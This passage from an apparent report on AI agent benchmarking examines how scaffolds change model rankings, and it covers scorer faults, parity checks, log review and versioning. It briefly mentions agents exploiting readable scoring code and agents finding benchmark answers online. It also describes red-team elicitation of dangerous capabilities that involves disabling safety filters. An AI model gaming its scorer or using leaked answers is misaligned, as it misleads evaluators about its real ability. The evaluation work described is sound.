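They also distinguish between using a leaderboard to rank complete agents, each with the scaffold it ran in, and using it to rank the models themselves, in a way that should still hold in other scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability across the nine benchmarks ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. A leaderboard can therefore be excellent for choosing among the agents it lists but nearly useless for deciding which model is better in general.

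More tasks do little to fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*V*<sub>model</sub> / (*V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>interaction</sub> / *n*)

where *V* is the variance of each effect and *n* is the number of scaffolds. The scaffold effect itself is missing from the formula because it raises or lowers all the models together, which leaves their order unchanged. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 0.5, two give 0.67 and four give 0.8.

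Hardy and colleagues estimate that, in HAL, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator with money for more runs on that benchmark should therefore add another scaffold rather than more tasks.

Their combined analysis of all nine benchmarks doesn't settle whether models or scaffolds matter more overall, since it gives a probability of about 50% that the model effect is larger. It does suggest, with a probability of 84%, that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they help with. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore solve different tasks, which matters to anyone whose work resembles only some of those tasks.

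### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies differ in the systems they include and in how they summarise the results. Including weak models makes the model look more important, and averaging over many benchmarks makes the scaffold look less important. Reporting the largest gap for a single model makes the scaffold look more important, as does choosing models that are close together. The summary also depends on what the researchers wanted to know:

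| Question | Useful measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stronger model or a better scaffold help more, over a wide range of models and work? | Range of model averages compared with range of scaffold averages | The model range is 5.2 times as large (Shi and colleagues) |
| How much could another scaffold change the score of a model already in use? | Gap between that model's scores in different scaffolds | 5 to 9.5 points for nine of ten models on office tasks, 39 for the other (Yao and colleagues) |
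| Would the order of these models hold in another scaffold? | Agreement between scaffolds | 0.151 to 0.852, depending on the benchmark (Hardy and colleagues) |
| Which of these finished agents is best? | Reliability of the ranking of complete agents | 0.935 to 0.994 (Hardy and colleagues) |

The answers in the table are compatible. A company that uses GPT-5-nano and wants much better results should probably change the model first. A company choosing between two leading models should test both in the scaffold it plans to use, because a ranking from another scaffold may not hold.

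The third question is the one most readers of a model leaderboard have in mind, but it is the hardest to answer because answering it requires several scaffolds and repeated runs. A table in which every model ran in the same scaffold contains no information about the interaction between model and scaffold, however many tasks it covers. A 20-point lead on a benchmark like VitaBench, where scaffolds make little difference, would probably hold in another scaffold, but Kimi's 27-point lead over Qwen on SWE-bench did not hold when the scaffold changed.

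Researchers running a crossed study also have to decide which scaffolds to include. Three versions of one scaffold may differ mainly in a few settings, while five separate products differ in their tools, prompts and stopping rules. Including an old scaffold that no one would use with a current model can create a large effect with no practical importance. For a claim about models in general, the scaffolds should be ones that people might reasonably choose for the work. Even then, some may have been built with one of the models in mind.

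## Whether identical conditions are fair to every model

If changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking, whoever chooses the shared scaffold can influence which model wins. Identical conditions are one way to make a comparison fair, but people also call two other arrangements fair, and the three can produce different winners.

### Three meanings of a fair comparison

An evaluator can run every model with the same code. Another option is to put the same effort into elicitation for each model, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get its best performance, and accept that the code will end up different. A third is to compare each system in the strongest scaffold anyone has built for it. The scores below are invented.

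| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold for all three | 50 | 46 | 40 |
| After a week's work on each model | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Strongest known scaffold for each | 60 | 64 | 72 |

Suppose three models run in the same scaffold. Model A wins because the scaffold happens to suit the way it works. Model B misinterprets a tool description, which an engineer can fix within a week. Model C's developer trained it to work in a different scaffold, which an outsider can't rebuild in that time.

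Each arrangement can favour some models without anyone intending it. The author of a shared scaffold usually tests it on one or two models while writing it, so only those models receive any elicitation. Equal effort is hard to measure, and giving each model a week of an evaluator's time doesn't account for the months that a developer may have spent fitting a model to a scaffold before release. Comparing each system at its best favours popular models, because more people have tried to improve their scores, and the comparison goes out of date whenever someone succeeds.

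### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The HAL team first ran all its models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code. After checking his results for three days, the team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. It reports a score of 78% under the original grading and 95% after the grading was changed.

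The grading had two main faults. First, to allow for small variations, the benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs, but when all three runs gave the same number, the range excluded even tiny rounding differences. Second, some questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The team marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct by hand and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

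Switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 19 of 45 tasks to 35 of 45, and correcting the grades raised it to 42 of 44. The corrections marked eight answers as correct, but the total rose by only seven, so one of them had probably been counted as correct already. About two-thirds of the 53-point rise came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading. This split is approximate because the team corrected the grades only for Claude Code, and the same grading faults may have lowered CORE-Agent's score.

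Carlini also ran three other Claude models. The exact scores come from *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's leaderboard for the benchmark, and use the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in CORE-Agent, last in Claude Code, and third if each model gets the better of its two scores. The rankings differ even though one company makes all the models and Claude Code.

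Each score comes from a single run. With 45 tasks, the standard error of each change is about ten points if the two runs are independent, so only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be luck. The loss for Opus 4.1 is four tasks. Claude Code was cheaper for all four models, by about a fifth for Opus 4.1 and more than 40% for Opus 4.5, although these costs exclude discounts for cached input.

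The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so one scaffold could serve every model. The team suggested that this assumption may have failed because Anthropic tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### The 2026 follow-up

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, made a corrected version of the benchmark. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, repaired or removed the affected tasks, and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. They then tried three models in three scaffolds each, with these results (reasoning setting in brackets):

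| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (none) | 82.1% (on) | 89.7% (on) |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% (none) | 82.1% (none) | 92.3% (adaptive) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium) | 84.6% (high) | 94.9% (medium) |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent has shrunk from 36 points to 8 points (three tasks), and even that might come from the reasoning setting. The original gap is therefore weak evidence of how the two scaffolds compare on sound tasks. Corrected grading probably explains part of the change, but the set of tasks also changed, so comparing the two gaps doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

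Opus 4.6's result weakens both of the HAL team's explanations. The model is newer than Opus 4.5 and solved three more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, so CORE-Agent's instructions don't hold back every strong model, and a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. The difference could be luck, but it doesn't suggest that Opus 4.6 needs Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 is a much clearer case, solving 20 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would put it 49 points behind Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4 leads by one task when each model runs in its developer's own scaffold.

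Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out what CORE-Agent changed. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 used a vision model to read its answer from a chart in 56% of its runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This method had a pass rate of 93% when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half when the agent had abandoned the original code. Agents in CORE-Agent were also less likely to repair a fault in the paper's code directly and more likely to rewrite the code from scratch. On the 26 tasks where different runs tried both approaches, direct repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%.

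In one task, the links to the paper's data pointed to a folder from another run, so the input folder looked empty. Opus 4.6 replaced the links and passed. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Conditions were identical for both models, yet the result depended on whether they could repair the evaluator's mistake. Coping with a broken set-up is a useful skill, but the benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can reproduce a paper.

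### General and specialised scaffolds

CORE-Agent is a specialised scaffold, and HAL also has a generalist one. Kapoor and colleagues set up both kinds on only three of their nine benchmarks, and they discarded the specialised scaffold on one of these, TAU-bench, because of a data leak. They can therefore compare the two kinds only on CORE-Bench Hard and the small SWE-bench subset.

On CORE-Bench Hard, the strongest Claude models scored lower in the generalist scaffold than in the specialised CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 36% in the generalist scaffold, and Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning scored 44% and 29%. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 31% or 33% in the generalist scaffold, depending on the reasoning setting. A specialised scaffold can include advice that a general one lacks, such as where a paper's repository usually keeps its instructions.

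But a general scaffold can also score well. Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programming in general, beat CORE-Agent with three of the four models that Carlini tried. The generalist agent's poor results may be due as much to the quality of that scaffold as to its wide scope. An evaluator who uses one general scaffold across many benchmarks gets comparable conditions, but should expect scores below what each model can reach.

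### Two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3

The scaffolds in CORE-Bench differed in many ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, provides a simpler case in which the main difference is what the model can remember. It introduces a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score depends on how efficiently the agent uses its actions compared with people.

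The news site The Decoder reported that, at launch, the official leaderboard gave every model the same system prompt and allowed no custom scaffolds. The foundation wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who might build a system for the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected to these conditions. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The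 model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize later found a similar effect with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results from two set-ups on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. It calls both set-ups "harnesses", though this report would call them scaffolds. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

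| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

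The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the adapter, effort makes almost no difference to the score, and the order of those six results may be chance because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. When the model has no memory of its earlier reasoning, its score depends much more on how hard it thinks before each move.

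Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so too. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better memory. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still 55 points ahead of Sol. Sol's 38.3% can't be used instead of its 7.8%, because OpenAI measured it on the public games. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, but it did so with the Provider Adapter, so that finding doesn't apply to its 62.7% result.

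ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is reasonable to test, but it favors some models over others. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, so removing it deprives them of something they have learned to use. A model trained to write thorough notes would lose less. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. Human testers remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the human test in this respect.

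### The case for one shared scaffold

A shared scaffold still has strong advantages, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain well in *Claw-Eval*. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, from office workflows to conversations with a simulated client, and they ran 14 models in the same scaffold, which they built themselves. The scaffold's code has no prompts, branches or retry rules for particular models, and anyone can check this in the published source.

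An evaluator might decide against using products such as Claude Code as a common harness for two reasons. Products use different tools and retry rules, so a score reflects the product's engineering as well as the model. Products also change with each release, and after an update nobody can reproduce the old score. Fixing the product's version helps only while the company's servers still support it, so open code that the evaluator controls is safer for a benchmark that has to last several years.

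Code with no model-specific branches can still suit some models better than others. Ye and colleagues say they checked that their scaffold favours no model family, but their evidence is mainly about Claude models, which they observe don't lead on every measure. For example, in the conversation tasks, the best non-Claude models passed 92.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 89.5% for the best Claude model. With only 38 tasks, that is a difference of one task. Even a larger gap wouldn't show that the scaffold is neutral, because a scaffold can raise a model's scores without putting it first.

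Their other evidence is the share of tool calls that the scaffold rejected for not fitting the expected format, which was 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four models from other companies had lower rates than Opus. This is good evidence that the format wasn't designed around Claude. But the rate for all 14 models was 3.3%, and these six were all at or below 2.1%, so some of the other eight must have been above 3.3%. The format suits some models better than others, and counting rejected calls would miss problems such as a model using a tool correctly but too rarely.

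Ye and colleagues used a better method to check for another kind of bias. In the conversation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 played the client and also graded the answers, which might have helped Claude models. They reran three of the models with GPT-5.4 in its place, and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first both times, and its lead was no smaller. They could test the scaffold in the same way, by running some of the tasks in a second scaffold to see whether the ranking changed.

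Even this study doesn't treat every model identically, since it ran each one at the highest reasoning setting that model offers. This is closer to comparing systems at their best. The choice matters because models respond very differently to the setting. Between low and high reasoning, the share of general tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three attempts rose by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

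### The case for native scaffolds

Someone who pays for Claude Code or Codex wants to know how well that product works, and a score from a research scaffold doesn't measure that. Native scaffolds also give a better idea of the best that current systems can do, because developers can train a model and build its scaffold together, which independent evaluators can't do however much effort they put into prompts.

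In GDPx, a test of long professional tasks, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran models in their own scaffolds where possible, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12% in Claude Code, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% in Antigravity and GPT-6 Astra 9.6% in Codex. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus and Astra in three fields, and that Astra comes first when those fields are left out. The original ranking is useful to buyers, who face the same filters, but less useful to researchers who want to know which model is most capable.

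A model may perform best in a scaffold built by someone other than its developer. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed all the levels in a scaffold from Nvidia, according to TNW. Evaluators who want to compare systems at their best therefore have to look beyond the developers' own scaffolds, and they can never be sure they have found the best one for each model.

### Tuning a scaffold to the test

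Developers who are free to improve a scaffold can also fit it to one benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues describe how this can happen without intent to cheat. A developer runs the benchmark, looks at the failures, and adjusts a prompt, a time limit or a rule for recovering from errors. Each change raises the score, but some help only with the quirks of that benchmark.

The Decoder reports that in ARC-AGI-3 tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold's strategies did not transfer to the unfamiliar game. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves, by contrast, adds no information about any game and is also useful for other work. A ban on all custom scaffolds rules out both. A more precise rule would allow general features and ban knowledge of the tasks, although evaluators would have to judge some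 borderline cases.

New tasks are the best check for tuning. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 versions of Codex CLI on 19 extra tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the main benchmark doesn't cover. The scores ranged from 84% to 100%, close to the 85% to 97% on the main set, so Codex's success doesn't depend on the main benchmark's papers. Similarly, when outsiders submit a system, ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if the results on public and semi-private games are within 15 points of each other.

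Hidden tasks also make equal effort more practical. An evaluator could give each model's team the same practice tasks and the same number of trial runs, then freeze the scaffolds and run the hidden tasks once. The teams might still differ in skill, but none could tune its scaffold to the hidden tasks.

### Why safety tests need strong elicitation

Some tests check for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, so that a developer can decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For that decision, whether anyone could get the model to do the dangerous thing matters much more than how the model ranks against others.

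A high score is then stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a test network in a poor scaffold has shown that it can do so, but a failure may be due to either the model or the scaffold. Suppose that CORE-Bench measured a dangerous skill, and that a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 60% or more. GPT-5.4's score of 51% in CORE-Agent would not have triggered them, although it scores 95% in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. Running every other model in CORE-Agent as well would not have prevented this error.

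Evaluators running a safety test should therefore put in at least as much effort as a capable attacker would. They should try several scaffolds, give the model the tools an attacker would have, set generous token and time limits, and refine the prompts until further changes stop helping. To measure what the model could do without safeguards, they also have to turn off safety filters and deal with refusals, because a model that refuses to try gets the same zero as one that can't do the task. The GDPx results show how much filters can affect a score even in a test of ordinary professional work.

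Picking the highest of several noisy scores slightly exaggerates a model's ability. This is a flaw in a ranking, but in a safety test it errs on the side of caution, and the evaluator can check the score by repeating the best run. Underestimating ability is more dangerous, because people keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. A model that scores just below a threshold at release may score above it a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level of ability they fear.

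Developers also have less reason to question a low score on a safety test. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because it seemed far too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A surprisingly low hacking score might not get the same scrutiny, because it would be good news for a company that wants to release the model. Safety reports should therefore describe which scaffolds the evaluators tried and how much each one changed the score, so that outsiders can judge whether the evaluators made a serious effort to raise it.

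### Reporting a shared and a native result

ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both of its set-ups, which is a good solution for most leaderboards. Results from the shared set-up let readers compare models under the same conditions, and results from the other show what a model can do with its developer's own features. A large gap between the two may also mean that the shared scaffold is limiting the model's performance.

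On the corrected CORE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.4 looks like a weak model if only its CORE-Agent score is reported. If a reader could compare that score, 51%, with the 95% it gets with another scaffold, they would suspect the scaffold. But if the evaluators had chosen OpenCode as their shared scaffold, the two scores would have been 85% and 95%, and readers probably wouldn't have suspected it. The size of the gap depends on the shared scaffold as well as the model, so a small gap doesn't prove that the shared conditions are fair to every model.

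Two columns also make it easier to compare the wrong numbers, as happened with Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Readers can safely compare two models within the shared column, but within the native column they are comparing complete agents. Comparing the two columns for one model shows the effect of the scaffold if the reasoning effort is the same. Comparing one model's native score with another's shared score has no clear meaning. A leaderboard can discourage this by ranking each column separately and leaving missing results blank.

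The native column will often have blanks, because many open models don't have their own scaffold. Running everything twice is also expensive. Astra's two runs at maximum effort cost more than $43,000 together. An evaluator who can't afford both should choose based on who will read the results. People buying an agent need the native result, while researchers comparing models will usually learn more from a second shared scaffold, because it also shows whether the ranking depends on the first scaffold.

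## Errors in shared code, and the checks and records that expose them

A mistake in a common harness affects every system tested with it, while a mistake in one group's own script affects only that group's results. Shared code usually gets more review, so it may contain fewer mistakes, but they can be harder to notice because nobody has results from separate code to compare against.

### How one fault changes a comparison

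Suppose three agents attempt 100 tasks, and a sound test would score them 60, 55 and 50. The effect of a fault depends on which agents it touches:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong reference answers on five tasks that all three agents solve | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Twenty ordinary tasks become impossible | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| The scorer misses ten of B's correct answers because of their format | 60 | 45 | 50 |

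The wrong reference answers lower every score by five points, so the gaps between agents stay the same. This doesn't affect which agent comes out best, but the scores understate how much of the work each agent can do. The impossible tasks lower the best agent's score the most, because it would have passed more of them if they had been possible. The gaps shrink by a fifth, but the order stays the same. Only the formatting fault changes the ranking, by moving B from second place to last.

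Faults that affect only some systems are therefore the main danger in a comparison. They often arise where systems differ, such as in output formats, providers' rate limits or the settings a translation layer supports.

### Two faults that survived until after the runs

Kapoor and colleagues tested models on tau-bench's airline tasks with a few-shot agent, which shows the model worked examples before each task. The agent came from the benchmark's official repository, and its examples file contained examples from the test set, so the models saw part of the test in their instructions. The team discovered the leak through an automated review of the logs, but only after paying for the runs, and dropped every result from this agent.

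The final scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Other groups using the official scaffold would have had the same leak, so matching results would not have ruled it out. A short program that compared the example file with the test tasks could have found the overlap before the first paid run.

The Harbor adapter for GAIA2 had the opposite effect and made some tasks impossible. GAIA2 puts agents in a simulated environment where events happen while they work. On the affected tasks, the scorer waited for events that the adapter never triggered, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. Shi and colleagues found this fault in all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review for Harbor-Index. Their large study had already run every task 48 times, so these four alone had used up 192 attempts.

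The reviewers found the fault because they were looking at tasks that strong agents rarely passed. From 6,627 tasks, the team kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. An AI reviewer cut these to 307, which people then checked. They rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

That share doesn't apply to benchmark tasks in general, because a search for tasks that nobody passes will collect broken ones. The search also misses faults that raise scores. If a scorer accepts wrong answers, the task looks easy, and the difficulty filter removes it before a person sees it.

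### Answers with a known score

The cheapest way to test a scorer is to give it an answer whose score is already known. A reference solution should pass, but Harbor's contributors found that many benchmarks fail on their own solutions:

| Benchmark | Reference solutions that passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99.2% of 500 | Data or infrastructure errors on four tasks |
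| SWE-bench Pro | 97% of 731 | 15 invalid patches and nine time-outs |
| GSO, a test of making code faster | 89 of 102 | Measured speeds varied between runs |
| FeatureBench, on Docker | 200 of 200 | Nothing |
| FeatureBench, on Modal's hosted sandboxes | 198 of 200 | A download timed out and a program crashed |

An agent might still pass a task whose reference solution is invalid, so these figures aren't strict upper limits on a score, but they show which tasks need attention. In the FeatureBench rows, the same solutions failed in only one place, which is a reason to run the check on the machines that will run the evaluation.

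Some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench (a set of competitive programming problems), have no reference solutions. For AlgoTune, the Harbor team submitted the original program unchanged and checked that its speed-up was close to 1.

Reference solutions test only whether a right answer passes. An evaluator should also submit an empty answer and a plausible wrong one, which should both fail, and a correct answer in an unusual form, which should pass. The customer-counting scorer from earlier might not survive the last check. It compares the file's contents with "1482", but an agent that writes the number with the command `echo` also adds a line break at the end. Unless the `read` function removes the line break, that agent fails, while an agent that writes the file in Python without a line break passes. The repair is short:

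```python
def score(sandbox):
    return sandbox.read("/answer.txt").strip() == "1482"
```

This is a fault that strikes only some systems, and the reference solution would not reveal it if its author happened to use Python.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding benchmarks by staff of the company Tessl, makes a related argument for testing parts separately. After a full run, developers may know that something failed but not which part to fix. The paper also recommends scorers that check behaviour or compare several implementations, because tests derived from a single solution can reject valid alternatives.

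Agents may also exploit scoring code that they can read or change, which is a reason to isolate it from them.

### Parity experiments

Converting a benchmark to a new harness can introduce faults that the original did not have. According to Shi and colleagues, small differences in prompts, tools, default settings, container images or scoring scripts can shift scores by several points. A parity experiment tests for such shifts by running the same agent on both versions.

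In Harbor's procedure, both sides use the same agent, model, tools, prompt template and settings. Contributors normally run each side three times and report the mean with its standard error, *s*/√*k*, where *s* is the standard deviation across the *k* runs. The adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. If they don't, contributors look for the fault and run the experiment again.

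Suppose the original version scores 40, 43 and 46 in three runs, and the converted version scores 38, 41 and 44. The means are 43 and 41, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The two-point difference has a standard error of 2.4, so the adapter passes. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about seven points either side of that difference. The conversion could be lowering the score by five points, and this experiment would not detect it. Ten runs per side with the same spread would narrow the interval to about three points either way.

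The rule also makes it easier for noisy benchmarks to pass, since larger standard errors allow larger gaps. A stricter rule would set an acceptable difference in advance, say three points, and require the whole interval to fit inside it.

Evaluators can learn more from the same runs by comparing them task by task. A task is worth checking if an agent passes it in all three runs of the original version and fails it in all three runs of the converted version. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing in either version, this would happen by chance in only about one in 64 such tasks.

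Using a cheap model keeps the cost of the comparison down, but if the model fails nearly every task, both versions score close to zero and agree even if the converted scorer rejects every correct answer. A model that passes about half the tasks can reveal faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them.

### When both versions need the same agent

If a benchmark already uses an agent that Harbor supports, contributors only have to match the agent's version and settings. If it has its own agent, they port that agent to Harbor. Many older benchmarks have no agent, because their designers expected a model to reply to one prompt. For these, contributors copy the original code and add a command-line agent to the copy.

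Adding an agent makes the two versions comparable with each other, but not necessarily with published scores. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, Shi and colleagues found that agents able to write code scored substantially higher than models that answered directly. An adapter can therefore pass a parity check and still produce scores that don't belong in a table of single-reply results.

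For SWE-bench Pro, contributors ran the parity experiment on 100 of the 731 tasks, chosen at random. If a fault affected four of the 731 tasks, a sample of this size would have about a 55% chance of including none of them.

Other adapters were checked through a chain of comparisons. For Aider Polyglot, a set of code-editing exercises, contributors compared the original with a Terminal-Bench version in two runs, then compared that version with Harbor's in a single run. A single run gives no standard error, and two small shifts in the same direction can add up to a larger one. Comparing the original directly with Harbor's version would give better evidence.

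### What a faithful copy keeps

A parity check can't expose a mistake that both versions share. If contributors had run tau-bench's few-shot agent on both versions, both runs would have included the leaked examples. The check also wouldn't have exposed the grading errors in CORE-Bench, since a faithful copy would have reproduced them.

The GAIA2 fault is more surprising because it was in the adapter. Harbor requires a parity experiment and code review for every adapter, so the fault probably got through both. Parity experiments are less likely to detect faults that affect hard tasks. If an agent would have solved each of four tasks a quarter of the time, making them impossible reduces its successes by only one on average, which is hard to distinguish from run-to-run variation.

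Correcting a benchmark during conversion creates another difficulty, because the new scores may differ from the original's because they are more accurate. AA-LCR tests reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens. Harbor's version drops one of the 100 tasks because its reference answer was wrong, and corrects the answers to two others. The clearest approach is to show parity with the original first, then make the corrections and publish the result as a new version.

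Code review can catch some mistakes that parity checks can't, because a reviewer can ask whether the original rule makes sense. But reviewers mostly see code, and a missing event may be visible only when the code runs, so someone also has to read the logs.

### Reading logs

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed their logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour described in a written rubric. They started with simple questions, such as whether a tool had failed, and refined them until each rubric was close to a decision tree. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics to 2,184 attempts.

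One rubric looked for barriers outside the agent's control, such as a crashed browser, a missing package or a search tool that had reached its rate limit:

| Benchmark | Failed attempts with a barrier | Successful attempts with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 40% | 11% |

These numbers are high enough to cast doubt on the assumption that every failure reflects a lack of ability. They don't show how many attempts failed because of the barriers, since an agent might have failed anyway. To find out, the researchers would have had to save the state of each attempt, remove the barrier and continue from there, which they couldn't afford. The AssistantBench contrast also comes partly from its rubric, which flags attempts that ended without a final answer, and those could hardly have succeeded.

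People then checked samples of GPT-5's flags. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on tau-bench, and all 31 flags for verification on CORE-Bench. With only 31 verification flags checked, their true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

This validation measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many problems GPT-5 missed. Kapoor and colleagues chose precision because looking for missed problems means reading long logs in full. Evaluators can roughly estimate how many were missed by reading a small random sample of unflagged attempts.

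A second model offers a weaker check. On one AssistantBench rubric, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shi and colleagues had two annotators label 200 failed attempts for 12 kinds of failure. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.66 with each other, while a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge reached 0.51 against the human labels. Half of the 12 rubrics had a kappa below 0.5 and were grouped under "Others" in the main results. The two studies used different rubrics, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to substitute agreement between two models for human validation.

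Evaluators need to read successful attempts as well as failed ones. Kapoor and colleagues found eight AssistantBench attempts in which the agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. An evaluator who read only failures would miss these, along with most other leaks and overly generous scorers.

### Versions

Repairing a fault can cause a new problem if people keep adding results to the same table. In the first example, if A and B ran before the wrong reference answers were corrected and C ran afterward, their scores would be 55, 50 and 50. C would appear to have caught up with B, even though the original fault affected all three agents equally.

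Any change that could affect a score therefore needs a new version number. This applies to the tasks, the scorer, the scaffold and the limits. Epoch AI's scaffold upgrade of February 2026, for example, divides its SWE-bench Verified results into two series. To connect the series, evaluators have to test some older models again:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 56 |
| Model B | 60 | 63 |
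| Model C, a new model | Not run | 66 |

C leads B by three points when both run on version 2, but by six when C's score is compared with B's old one. No fixed correction could have converted the old scores, because the change raised A's score by six points and B's by three. Nadgir and colleagues similarly reran Opus 4.5 on their corrected version of CORE-Bench to compare that model with newer ones.

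If only the scorer has changed and the harness saved every output, evaluators can grade the old outputs again without calling the model. If the prompt, environment or time limit has changed, they have to rerun the agent because it might have acted differently. If a company has retired a model and nobody can run it any more, its old score should stay in the old column.

Versions of a benchmark can share a name but have different tasks or tests. ReplicationBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from astrophysics papers, has 106 tasks in its original version and 90 in Harbor's. Harbor's version of FeatureBench has as many tasks as the original, but contributors removed tests that passed or failed unpredictably. Shi and colleagues plan to keep updating Harbor-Index, so a score on version 1.0 may not be comparable with one on a later version.

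A model can also change while its name stays the same. When DeepSeek released an updated R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it the same day under the old endpoint name. A results table would list evaluations from before and after the switch under one model, even though they had tested different versions.

### A run record

A run record collects the facts that someone would need to interpret a score, repeat the test or find out whether a known fault affected it. This invented example describes 200 attempts at the customer-counting task:

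| Field | Example entry | What a reader can check |
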